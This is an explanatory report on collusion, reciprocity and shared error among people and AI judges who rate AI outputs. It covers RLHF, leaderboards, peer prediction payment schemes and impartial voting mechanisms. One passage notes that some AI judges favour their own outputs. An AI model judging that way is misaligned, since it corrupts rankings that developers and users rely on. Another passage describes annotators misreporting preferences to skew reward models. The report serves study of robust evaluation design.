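# Collusion and reciprocity among raters who evaluate AI outputs

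## Who rates AI outputs and how ratings get traded

Companies that build AI systems use ratings to train their models and to compare them. A rater is a person or an AI model that scores, ranks or compares outputs such as chatbot answers, and a rater pool is all the raters whose judgements go into one result. Most methods for combining ratings assume that each rater reports their own honest opinion. Raters break that assumption when they collude, which means they coordinate to report something other than their own judgement for shared gain. They also break it when they reciprocate, which means they score someone well or badly because of the score they got, or expect to get, from that person. Economists and computer scientists have studied both behaviours among students who grade each other's homework, researchers who review each other's papers and contestants who judge each other's entries.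 There is less evidence on people and models that rate AI outputs, so a good part of the question is how far the older findings apply to them.

### Where the ratings come from

Developers buy many of their ratings from paid annotators. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes two jobs that one annotator, given the pseudonym Katya, did for Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. In the first, Katya joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing sample questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of criteria for what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. In the second, Katya assessed real conversations between a chatbot and its users, checking how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Managers referred to the company whose model it was only as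 "the client". Mercor reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

Public votes are a second source of ratings. Arena, a website that began as a Berkeley research project in 2023, shows visitors two answers from unnamed models, asks which is better, and ranks the models by the results. By June 2026, visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and Arena's paid service, which sells developers detailed analysis of their models' performance, had reached $100 million in annualized revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

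Raters are increasingly language models, known as AI judges, largely because they cost less. Lambert (2025) estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a human preference label costs from one dollar to ten or more, and an AI label less than a cent. AI judges can also grade answers against written criteria like those Katya's colleagues were drafting. Developers still buy human preferences, so the same model is often trained on ratings from both humans and AI judges.

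### From a label to a trained model

The standard method for turning preferences into a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describe much the same steps:

1. A language model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. If raters rank a longer list of answers, the developer often breaks the ranking up into pairs.
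2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on a large collection of these marks. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

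Raters take part only in step 1. In step 3, the reward model scores answers that people may never read, so a bias in the raters' labels continues to affect the language model after their work has ended.

What connects choices to numbers in step 2 is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has the score sA and answer B the score sB, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

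The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the scores. If sA = 2 and sB = 1, it is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Training finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

If a tenth of the raters in the same example agree to always mark B, whatever they prefer, A's share of wins drops from 73% to about 66%. The gap between the best-fitting scores shrinks by about a third, from 1 to 0.65. This collusion can't be detected from the fitted scores alone, because an honest pool that liked A a little less would have produced the same scores.

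Leaderboards can apply the formula to whole models instead of single answers. They usually report scores on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In late November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, listed the top two models at 1527 and 1520 points. With a seven-point lead, a model would be expected to win about 51 of 100 direct comparisons. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another, and IT之家 cautions that differences within the margin of error count as ties.

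Even when raters are honest, their combined ratings aren't a neutral measure of what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the combined score to a hidden voting rule, whose outcome depends on which comparisons the developer samples and how the training formula weights them. When groups of raters want different things, such a rule can give some of them a reason to misreport their preferences.

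### Seven behaviours that look alike

People use the word "collusion" loosely. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of how organisers check the work of online crowds, counts workers as colluding if they share information to gain an advantage. That definition would cover both someone who copies a friend's answers and a group that fixes scores. The behaviours below have different causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

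- Direct reciprocity is an exchange between two raters who score each other. Each marks the other up in return for a good rating, or down in return for a bad one. They may never have discussed it.
- A rating ring spreads the favour over a group. Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, describe a ring of three researchers in which a praises b's paper, b praises c's and c praises a's. No two of them have swapped reviews, so a search for mutual pairs finds nothing.
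- Sabotage means rating a rival below one's honest judgement to improve one's own standing. It takes only one person.
- Self-promotion is the same move in the other direction: a rater overrates their own work, or their employer's.
- Coordinated reporting for pay happens when the payment scheme rewards matching answers. Raters settle on something easy, such as always choosing the first answer shown, and collect. They needn't care which answer wins.
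- Copying from a common source also produces matching answers, with no deal behind them. Language models have made it much easier. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit people for paid studies, say they use language models for open-ended questions.
- Shared error requires no dishonesty whatever. Each rater judges alone and in good faith, and they all go wrong in the same direction because they had the same instructions or the same training.

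It can be very hard to distinguish some causes of agreement among raters using only their ratings. If eight raters all prefer the longer of two answers, they may have made a deal, asked the same chatbot, or just liked the long answer, which may even be the better one. Keeping the raters from talking to each other would break up a deal but wouldn't change the other cases.

### Three motives

Some raters are also being rated. Olckers and Walsh use the term "peer mechanism" for any contest in which the competitors also decide who wins. In a simple example, three people nominate one another for a single prize, and two of them tie with two nominations each. Either of the two can win outright by withholding the nomination they gave the other, even if they think the other deserves the prize. People do act on this kind of incentive. In one workplace study that their survey covers, employees marked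 down coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to be generous to coworkers who were not.

Other raters earn money by agreeing with each other. When an organiser has no answer key, the cheapest way to check a worker is against other workers. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) gives an example from ordinary practice, although its annotators labelled Reddit posts, not AI outputs. Eight people labelled each post as for Brexit, against it or neither. After two batches showed poor agreement, the researchers calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven. They threw out the labels of anyone who matched less than a quarter of the time and had those posts labelled again. Later they restricted the work to people with at least 20 labels and a match rate of at least one half.

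Agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one bad batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the other. Some of that rise was inevitable, because discarding people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. Most of the posts also took no side, so a worker who marked "neither" every time without reading would probably have passed the check, while a careful worker who noticed faint sarcasm might have scored worse. The check did catch people who were clicking at random, but it gave everyone else a reason to guess the popular answer. Peer prediction schemes, which pay raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, are meant to reward informative agreement without rewarding that kind of guess.

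The remaining motive is an outside stake, where the rater wants a particular result for reasons unconnected with their own rating or pay. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the finished model towards their own views. They prove that under one existing training method, a single such annotator can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The annotator feigns a strong preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about, which gives them extra influence over the features people do care about. The theorem applies to simplified reward models and does not establish how often real annotators try anything like this.

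Raters can also have an outside financial stake in the ratings. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* set out the terms of a betting market that would pay according to which model had the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon on 17 April 2026. Anyone holding a position had a financial reason to vote for one model over another, though this isn't evidence that anyone acted on it.

### Which motives apply where

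Students, contestants and reviewers mostly belong to the group they are rating. They often know who the others are and may well meet them again. Some, but not all, settings where people rate AI outputs share these features.

For paid annotators, the strongest motive is probably pay for agreement, at least where an organiser screens workers by how well they match. They don't compete with the chatbot for a prize, so findings about rivals who mark each other down barely apply to the basic task. Those findings apply more to the next tier, where workers review other workers' output. If the same people write and review, they are in much the same position as students in a peer-graded course. An outside stake is harder to act on when annotators aren't told whose model it is, though an annotator with strong political views can promote those views without knowing the client. Some annotators have a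 different kind of stake, such as Katya, who had lost earlier work to ChatGPT and was now training a model to do that work.

Collusion also depends on whether annotators can coordinate. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* distinguishes contests, where workers may know each other, from marketplaces, where they don't communicate, and describes network analysis of workers as better suited to contests. A project where several hundred annotators share a Slack channel doesn't fit the description of a marketplace very well. Evidence on collusion among acquaintances may therefore apply better to today's annotation projects than it did to the anonymous piecework of 2018.

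Public voters are in nearly the opposite position. They aren't on the leaderboard and earn nothing by matching other voters, so any stake they have comes from outside, such as a bet, loyalty to a brand or a job at one of the companies. A developer who organises votes for its own model is an exception, because it is a contestant. Research on contests is therefore a reasonable guide to what developers might do, but a poor guide to what ordinary visitors do.

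Of the raters covered here, AI judges look most like peer graders, since the same model can judge one comparison and compete in the next, and some judges favour their own outputs. But an AI judge has no grade or promotion at stake, and "motive" may be the wrong word for whatever its training has produced. The outside stake belongs to whoever picks the judge. Training a judge to match other raters' labels is roughly equivalent to paying a person for agreement. Findings that depend on friendship or resentment among people probably apply poorly to AI judges, but calculations of what a scoring rule rewards still hold. Judges can also share errors without any motive, and models with similar training data are obvious candidates for this.

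There are four main views on how to protect a rater pool. The first is to pay raters so that honest reports earn the most, even with no correct answer to compare them with. The second is to control who rates whom, so that a rating can't help the person who gives it or be returned as a favour. The third is to compare a sample of the ratings with trusted answers and penalise the raters who fail. The fourth is to expect some raters to collude and combine the ratings in a way that limits the damage, for example by taking a median across raters, as Kleine Buening and colleagues propose. Olckers and Walsh sort the remedies for peer mechanisms into much the same groups as the first three (rewards, impartial rules and audits) and set aside the problem of how to combine ratings. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether the raters can talk to each other, whether anyone has a trusted answer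 and what it costs to get one, how much of the pool is dishonest, and whether the bad ratings come from a deal at all. The last question matters because better pay and stricter separation do little about a mistake that everyone makes in good faith.

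## First view: pay raters so that honest reports earn the most

Peer prediction still compares raters with one another, but it sets payments so that an honest report has a higher expected payment than a guess at the popular answer. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 with online reviews in mind. Its main appeal is that it needs no answer key. Many questions about AI outputs, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder, have no correct answer, and getting a trusted answer to the rest can cost more than the ratings. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, argue that checking a random sample of the work against known answers wastes too much effort to be practical at scale, although supporters of spot checks disagree.

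The method relies on a rater's own reaction being evidence of how others will react. Suppose raters approve of a chatbot's answers 82% of the time, and one rater finds a particular answer poor. That rater should now expect a lower approval rate for it, say 60%. If the organiser pays $1 for any match with another rater's report, the rater still earns more by saying "good" (60 cents on average) than "poor" (40 cents). But if a match on "poor" pays $3, the honest report earns $1.20 on average and the lie 60 cents. Raters who liked the answer still earn more by saying so. They expect about 87% of others to like it too, so they would average 87 cents for "good" and 39 cents for "poor".

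Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the general method in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. The organiser uses each rater's report to forecast what another rater will say in their own report, called the reference report, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. A rater who lies causes a forecast that they believe is wrong, and so expects to earn less. To make the forecasts, the organiser has to know in advance how raters' opinions relate to each other, and much of the later research is about removing that requirement.

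### The plumber

Jurca and Faltings (2009) give an example about plumbers in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*. Everyone believes that 80% of plumbers are good and 20% are bad. A good plumber satisfies 90% of clients and a bad one 15%, so a new client expects a 75% chance of being satisfied. Alice hires a plumber named Bob. If he does good work, she becomes 96% sure that he is a good plumber and puts the chance that his next client will be satisfied at 87%. If he does bad work, those figures are 32% and 39%.

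A review site then asks Alice for a report and pays only if it matches another client's. A match on "bad" pays $2.62 and a match on "good" pays $1.54. If the other client is honest, Alice can expect the following:

- After good work, "good" earns 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34, and "bad" earns 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34.
- After bad work, "good" earns 0.39 × $1.54 = $0.60, and "bad" earns 0.61 × $2.62 = $1.60.

The two prices are chosen so that an honest report earns exactly a dollar more than a false one, whether the client's experience was good or bad. Averaged over good and bad experiences, an honest client earns about $1.40. This is a truthful equilibrium, meaning that when everyone reports honestly, nobody gains by changing alone.

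Unfortunately, honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If all clients report "bad" whatever happened, every report matches and everyone collects $2.62. A client who reports "good" instead matches nobody and gets nothing. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports ignore what clients are rating. Reporting "good" every time is another one, and it pays $1.54. Jurca and Faltings point out in an earlier paper, *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, that both pay better than honesty.

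Changing the prices wouldn't help. Two honest clients of the same plumber sometimes have different experiences, and in this example their reports match only about 80% of the time. Their average pay therefore combines the two prices with zero, and is always below the higher price. Clients who agree in advance to give the better-paid answer collect the higher price every time. Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that every two-answer scheme with a single reference report has this flaw.

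Raters can collude through very simple coordination. Jurca and Faltings discuss the ESP Game, which showed two strangers the same picture and gave them points when they typed the same label. The game collected many labels, but a popular blog could have ruined it by advising all players to type "the".

### Paying most for near-agreement

The fix is to compare each report with several others, but adding reference reports isn't enough by itself. With three of them, the cheapest payments that keep honesty an equilibrium go only to raters who agree with all three. With the plumber's numbers, Jurca and Faltings's formula gives an honest client about $1.15, while clients who all said "bad" would each earn about $3.27. An organiser who only minimised the budget would therefore get a scheme that is cheaper than the first one but easier to exploit.

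Jurca and Faltings's solution uses the fact that even good plumbers disappoint someone occasionally. Honest reports should therefore contain some disagreement, and the organiser can pay for the pattern that honest clients would produce. Their payments for the plumber are:

- $12.37 for "bad" if exactly two of the three other clients also said "bad";
- $6.29 for "good" if exactly two of the three others also said "good";
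- a token amount for contradicting three others who all agree;
- nothing in all other cases.

If everyone says "bad", nobody earns anything, and the first person to say "good" collects the token amount, so the agreement breaks down. The amounts also rule out a plan in which everyone reports the opposite of what they saw. Honest reporting is then the only equilibrium in which all clients follow the same rule, but it costs the organiser about $1.82 per honest report.

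A cheaper version leaves the uninformative equilibria in place but makes them less profitable than honesty. Honest clients earn about $1.30, and unanimous liars earn a fraction less. This version relies on clients choosing the better-paid equilibrium even though the gap is tiny, but they no longer gain anything by coordinating to lie.

The 2009 paper gives two figures for the minimum group size. Its introduction gives at least four reference reports, but its proof requires four participants, which means three reference reports for each. The proof's figure is correct because the organiser needs two different patterns of near-agreement, one that favours "good" and one that favours "bad", and neither can be unanimous. Three reference reports allow two such patterns, with either one or two positives, whereas two reports can only split one each. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed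 Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, also call it a three-peer design.

### How much collusion the payments can resist

Everyone following one rule is the easiest form of collusion, since a public post can announce the rule to people who never meet. It is harder to give different people different lies, because someone has to know who they are. Side payments make a group more dangerous still, as it can compensate any member who loses money by the plan. The usual case is one person who runs several accounts and cares only about the total. Jurca and Faltings work through the combinations:

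| Who colludes | What they can do | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Agree on one rule in advance | Honesty can be the only equilibrium of this kind |
| Everyone | Agree on different roles in advance | Dishonest equilibria always remain, but none need be better for all members |
| Everyone | Compare notes after seeing the item | No payment rule makes honesty strictly best |
| Everyone | Make side payments | Nothing works |
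| Some, with the rest honest | Agree on one rule in advance | A solution existed in every simulation, but there is no proof |
| Some, with the rest honest | Agree on different roles in advance | With four raters, one honest outsider is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium |
| Some, with the rest honest | Make side payments | One honest report is enough, but the cost can be enormous |

The third row has a short proof. Suppose Alice knows that two of her three reference reports are positive. For honesty to be strictly best, "good" has to pay more than "bad" if she liked the work, and "bad" has to pay more than "good" if she didn't. But what each answer pays depends only on the reference reports, which are the same in both cases, so both conditions can't hold. Peer prediction therefore works only if raters are unsure what the others will say.

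That is a problem for annotation projects like the one Katya described, where several hundred people share a Slack channel. If everyone whose report affects a rater's pay has discussed the item there, adjusting the pay can't restore the incentive to be honest. An organiser can help by using a reference rater from outside the conversation, but then the protection comes partly from controlling who is compared with whom.

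The most encouraging results are for cases where at most half of the raters collude, without side payments. The organiser can then often set payments that make honesty a colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do. Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems and found such payments for the largest possible coalition in more than 95% of them. Resisting collusion cost almost nothing while colluders made up less than a third of the raters, but the cost rose steeply above that. They also prove that no payments can guarantee this when more than half of the raters collude.

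Multiple accounts are much more expensive to deter. In the plumber example, the largest payment needed is $45.54 if Alice controls three of the six reports on Bob, and $5,569 if she controls five. An organiser would do better to spend the money on checking identities.

Whoever sets the payments also has to guess how many raters will collude. Payments that protect against two colluders out of four cost about $1.25 per honest report, but if all four collude and report "bad", each earns $1.58. Jurca and Faltings caution that even a scheme built for a large coalition isn't guaranteed to stop a smaller one, although they expect it to in practice.

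This approach assumes that raters care only about what the organiser pays them, which isn't true of someone with an outside stake, such as a bettor on a model leaderboard. The organiser can increase how much more an honest report earns than a false one, but the total bill grows in proportion. Under the original plumber scheme, offsetting a $50 gain from each false report would mean paying honest raters about $70 a report, which is too much for a preference label that normally costs a few dollars.

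### Comparing agreement across items

Raters of AI outputs usually judge many items, and this gives the organiser another way to spot empty agreement. Two people who always say "good" agree on the same answer, but they would also "agree" if one were judging a poem and the other a tax calculation. Dasgupta and Ghosh pay each rater for agreement on a shared item minus the agreement to be expected between different items. In its simplest form:

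1. The organiser picks an item that both raters judged, and gives one point if their reports match.
2. The organiser picks another item that only the first rater judged, and a third that only the second rater judged.
3. If the reports on those two unrelated items match, the organiser takes one point away.

Suppose half of all answers are good and half are bad, and careful raters judge 80% of them correctly. On a shared item, two raters are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. On unrelated items they agree half the time. Honest raters therefore score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Raters who always say "good" agree on shared and unrelated items alike, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who flip coins also average 0.

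More generally, if raters have accuracy p and a share h of the items is good, the honest score is 2(2p − 1)²h(1 − h). (The paper's simplified formula omits the 2, but this doesn't affect its conclusions.) Because of the factor h(1 − h), the honest score falls from 0.18 to about 0.03 if 95% of the items are good. An organiser looking for rare faults would have to raise the payments several-fold to make careful reading worthwhile, and luck would then play a large part in what each rater earned.

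Dasgupta and Ghosh also deal with effort, which the plumber example leaves out. Alice would have found out how good her plumber was anyway, but an annotator forms an opinion only because someone is paying for it. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if raters differ in skill and treat items differently. If each item also has some chance, even a small one, of reaching a trusted rater who is honest and more accurate than a coin toss, working hard and reporting honestly is essentially the only equilibrium. The organiser doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are.

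This is a big improvement on the plumber scheme because the organiser no longer needs to know the probabilities, and constant answers earn nothing. But it assumes, as Dasgupta and Ghosh say in a footnote, that raters don't know who their co-raters are and so can't collude.

### When raters share the wrong signal

Raters who don't read items properly can still agree more often on the same item than on different ones if they all base their reports on the same easily visible feature. For example, they might say "good" if the prompt begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet and "bad" otherwise. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the raters agree every time on a shared item and half the time on unrelated items, so they score 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. That is almost three times what honest raters with 80% accuracy earn. It is the highest average the scheme can give, and honest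 raters could equal it only by never making a mistake.

Shnayder and colleagues call features like this unintended signals, and give the length of an essay and the colour of a picture's top-left pixel as examples. They show that raters have no reason to switch to one of these if the intended signal produces more correlation than any alternative. That condition is hard to meet for ratings of AI outputs, because people judge quality differently but can easily agree on which answer is longer.

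Raters must agree beforehand to use an arbitrary code, since one who follows the alphabet while everyone else reads the answers will score 0. Copying a chatbot can work without an agreement, because its opinion has some connection with quality. Suppose the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of human raters. A rater who copies it scores 0.18 against a careful human, the same as an honest rater but with no work, and 0.50 against another rater who copies the same chatbot. If 34% of the pool copied (the share of Prolific participants who said they used language models for open-ended questions), a copier would average about 0.29 and an honest rater would still get 0.18.

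Copying can spread without anyone proposing it, because it pays as well as honesty from the start, takes less effort, and pays better as more people do it. The payment rule can't distinguish copying from insight, since both lead raters to agree about particular items. Real copiers would use different chatbots and prompts, so 0.29 is probably too high. Even so, copying seems a more serious weakness than the uninformative equilibria that the field focused on for its first decade. Multi-task payments deal with those equilibria, and it was never certain how often real people would find them. Shnayder and colleagues cite experiments with conflicting results.

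Shared error has the same effect, even when no rater takes a shortcut. If raters have all learned to mistake confidence for accuracy, they'll agree about confident wrong answers, and the scheme will pay them for agreeing and pay less to a rater who notices the mistake.

### More answers and fewer assumptions

Later schemes extend the comparison across items to more than two possible answers. On a scale from one to five, raters often give neighbouring grades, so under exact matching they can raise their pay by merging grades, for instance by both saying "one" whenever they think the grade is one or two. Exact matching is safe only if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely to come from a peer. Shnayder and colleagues tested this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with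 more.

Their alternative, Correlated Agreement, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers i and j, the organiser calculates

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same item) − P(i) × P(j)

A positive value means that the two answers occur together more often than by chance, so the organiser treats them as matching. Raters then have no reason to change a two to a one, because a two already counts as matching a peer's one. As before, raters gain points for matches on a shared item and lose points for matches on unrelated items.

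Shnayder and colleagues call the resulting guarantee informed truthfulness. No combination of strategies pays more in expectation than honesty from both raters, and any strategy that ignores the items pays strictly less. Honest raters collect every positive Δ and none of the negative ones, so no other strategy can collect more. A rater who always gives the same answer collects a whole row of Δ values, which add up to zero.

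The guarantee holds only if the items are interchangeable in advance and their order keeps raters from telling which ones earn points and which lose them. The organiser must also know which pairs of answers go together, or estimate this from a large number of items. Even then, other strategies may earn as much as honesty. If "ape" and "monkey" go together with all the same answers, a rater who sees an ape and writes "monkey" loses nothing. About half of the 104 course questions in the data had such interchangeable grades.

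*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) removes the need to know or estimate how raters' answers relate. The organiser splits the items into two groups and, for each group, makes a table counting how often each combination of the two raters' answers occurred. With two possible answers, the table has four cells, and its determinant is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells. If two raters both said "good" four times, both said "bad" four times, and disagreed once in each direction, the determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. A rater who always says "good" leaves half the table empty, which makes the determinant 0. The payment is the determinant from one group multiplied by the determinant from the other. On average, it is proportional to the square of what Kong calls determinant-based mutual information.

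Kong proves that honesty maximises a rater's expected pay whatever strategies the others use, which is a stronger property than equilibrium. If at least one well-informed peer is honest, honesty is strictly better than everything except a consistent relabelling of the answers. Informed truthfulness holds as well. The scheme needs only two raters and twice as many items as there are possible answers, so four items for a yes-or-no question. The proof assumes that:

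- items are similar in advance and independent of one another;
- each rater uses the same strategy on all of them;
- raters do not communicate;
- raters already have an opinion, so effort isn't part of the problem.

The guarantee that holds "whatever the others do" only covers raters who act separately on their own opinions, so it doesn't protect against collusion. Kong's paper mentions people who collude to answer with the first letter of the question, but leaves that problem to other work. In the earlier example with 80% accuracy, the quantity that Kong squares is 0.09 for honest raters and 0.25 for raters who share a perfect code. After squaring, raters who share the code earn nearly eight times as much as honest raters, compared with less than three times as much under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

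Because of the exception for relabelling, a saboteur who reports the opposite of every judgement would earn exactly as much as an honest rater. Swapping "good" and "bad" turns the determinant of 15 into −15, and multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive payment. The organiser could catch this from the sign, but only by assuming that most of the pool is honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the same saboteur would lose 0.18 per item when compared with honest peers.

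Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, observe that existing schemes of this kind all rely on some knowledge or assumption about how raters' opinions relate, and that the ones for multiple-choice questions can't in general make honesty strictly better than relabelling. Shnayder and colleagues consider relabelling unlikely in practice, since it takes coordination and earns nothing extra. That's reasonable for raters who only want money, but less reassuring about raters who want a particular model to lose.

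### Asking for forecasts, and scoring written reviews

A scheme that lacks prior knowledge can also ask the raters for it. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, raters give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The scheme rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Lu and colleagues mention a well-known question that shows why this can work, which is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect others to say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. "No" is then more common than predicted, so the scheme rewards it even though it is the minority answer.

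This is one of the few ideas in the field that helps somewhat with shared error, at least when a minority knows better and knows that it is a minority. However, the original scheme needs a very large number of raters for each item, and an AI developer may have three. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a later version works with small groups, but honest reports no longer earn the most because constant answers earn the maximum. Shnayder and colleagues also point out that an interface for reporting beliefs is awkward to design and that people reason badly about probabilities.

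Language models have made it feasible to score written comments, which seem harder to score than ratings. Lu and colleagues score a review by using a model to estimate how much it helps predict the text of another person's review of the same item. A second version gives credit only for what the review adds beyond a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, so that a reviewer gains little by repeating it. Before scoring, a language model rewrites the reviews in a common style, because otherwise two people could score well by writing in a similar style.

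Lu and colleagues tried this on reviews from Yelp and from ICLR, a machine learning conference. When they degraded a review, its score fell. On the ICLR data, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. The version that discounts the abstract penalised the machine-written reviews more heavily.

The method could be useful for the long written criteria that expert annotators now produce. But Lu and colleagues scored existing reviews, so no reviewer was trying to game the scoring. They also compared human reviews with reviews from models that are now several generations old, and they say the work would be largely superfluous if models wrote better reviews than careful humans. It is more worrying if two reviewers ask the same chatbot, since their reviews might predict each other very well and subtracting the abstract wouldn't remove everything they had in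 common.

### From expected scores to actual pay

Most of the guarantees above concern average scores, and they apply to raters' behaviour only if reward rises in a straight line with score. Organisers often use cut-offs instead. The researchers who collected the Brexit labels, for instance, dropped workers whose match rate fell below a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cut-off can undo the guarantee. Under one version of Correlated Agreement, a rater who always gives the same answer always scores zero. An honest rater scores higher on average but sometimes falls below zero by chance. If the organiser dismisses everyone with a negative score, raters can avoid the risk of dismissal by always giving the same answer.

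Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which an honest rater must have at least as good a chance as a dishonest one of reaching any given score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, including people who only care about earning a bonus or keeping the job. They find that no existing scheme meets this standard without strong assumptions. A simple way to meet it is to hold a lottery for a fixed prize, in which a higher score gives a better chance of winning. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already suggested this for raters who dislike risk. But the lottery adds so much noise that pay becomes a poor measure of who worked hard. Splitting the items into several groups and holding a lottery for each recovers some of the precision.

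For questions with two answers, Zhang and colleagues propose enforced agreement. The organiser decides in advance how many of each answer a rater should give, and randomly flips any surplus before counting matches. If the quota is 50 "good" and 50 "bad", a rater who says "good" 80 times has 30 of those flipped, so giving the popular answer too often gains nothing. In their tests, a half-and-half quota mostly did better than the other schemes that met the standard. Enforced agreement wouldn't stop raters who share a code, since they could use one that has them answer "good" half the time, which fits the quota and still makes their answers match perfectly.

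Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, question a different assumption, that raters see an item as simply good or bad. In their model, raters have a finer impression and say "good" if it exceeds some threshold. They first consider paying raters simply for agreement, with impressions that follow a bell curve centred on zero and an official threshold of 0.1. A rater with an impression of 0.11 ought to say "good". But because most items are closer to average, the rater puts the chance that a peer will say "good" at about 48%, so "bad" pays slightly better. Once borderline raters switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, raters just above it face the same choice, and the process continues until everyone says "bad" about every item.

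Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works much better, because the deduction for chance agreement pulls the threshold back from the extremes. In the bell-curve model, the threshold settles at zero wherever it starts, so raters call half of the items good and half bad. Frongillo and colleagues regard this as robust but inflexible, since the organiser can't choose the threshold. A developer who wanted annotators to keep "unacceptable" for the worst tenth of a chatbot's answers couldn't rely on the payments to maintain that standard. In the model, annotators would drift towards marking half of the answers unacceptable, without colluding or intending to mislead anyone.

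## Second view: arrange who rates whom so that favours cannot be returned

Payments can't restore honesty once raters have discussed an item with each other, and they become very expensive when an outsider offers a rater more than the organiser does. People who hold the second view change who rates whom instead of what raters are paid, so that raters gain nothing by lying or can't return a favour. The organiser doesn't need an answer key or any knowledge of how raters' opinions relate to one another. Most of the theory concerns pools whose members also compete with one another, such as annotators who review each other's work or AI models that judge each other's answers.

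### Why an ordinary vote rewards lying

A rule for choosing winners is impartial if a participant's ratings of others can't change that participant's own result. The three-person vote from Olckers and Walsh fails this test. Here a nominates both b and c, the two who tie if everyone is honest, and a coin toss settles ties:

| What b and c do | Nominations for b | Nominations for c | c's chance of winning |
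|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Only c withholds | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Only b withholds | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Both withhold | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Withholding the nomination raises c's chance by 50 percentage points whatever b does, and the same is true for b. If both withhold, each again has a 50% chance, and the organiser loses two of the four honest nominations.

A ban on self-ratings doesn't help here, since nobody in the example voted for themselves. It can also reverse a result that everyone agrees on. Suppose a gives 9 to itself and 8 to b, while b gives 6 to a and 5 to itself. Both think that a is better by one point. Without the self-ratings, a has 6 and b has 8, so b wins because a grades more generously. This could easily happen on a leaderboard where AI models grade each other.

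If participants care only about their own grade and not their rank, the organiser can make the rule impartial simply by basing each grade entirely on other people's reports. An annotation company could make rank irrelevant by paying workers for their own quality score, whatever their colleagues score.

### Separating voters from candidates

When there is a single prize, the organiser can stop people from voting in a contest that they might win. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, do this with a partition mechanism:

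1. The organiser tosses a coin for each participant to put them in one of two groups.
2. Another toss decides which group the winner will come from.
3. The organiser counts only the nominations that this group's members received from the other group.
4. The member with the highest count wins, and an order fixed in advance settles ties.

Only votes from people who can no longer win are counted. Suppose the favourite has 20 nominations. Half the time, the favourite is in the group from which the winner is chosen, and on average 10 of the 20 nominators are in the other group. In that case, the winner has at least as many nominations from the other group as the favourite does, so the winner's expected total is at least half of 10, or 5. In general, the rule guarantees that the winner's expected total is at least a quarter of the highest nomination count. It can't guarantee more, because if there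 is only one nomination in a large pool, the person who received it wins only about a quarter of the time.

The loss shrinks as the number of winners grows, and the guarantee approaches the full count. For 1,000 winners, Alon and colleagues would use ten groups. They suggest that a conference could select its papers this way.

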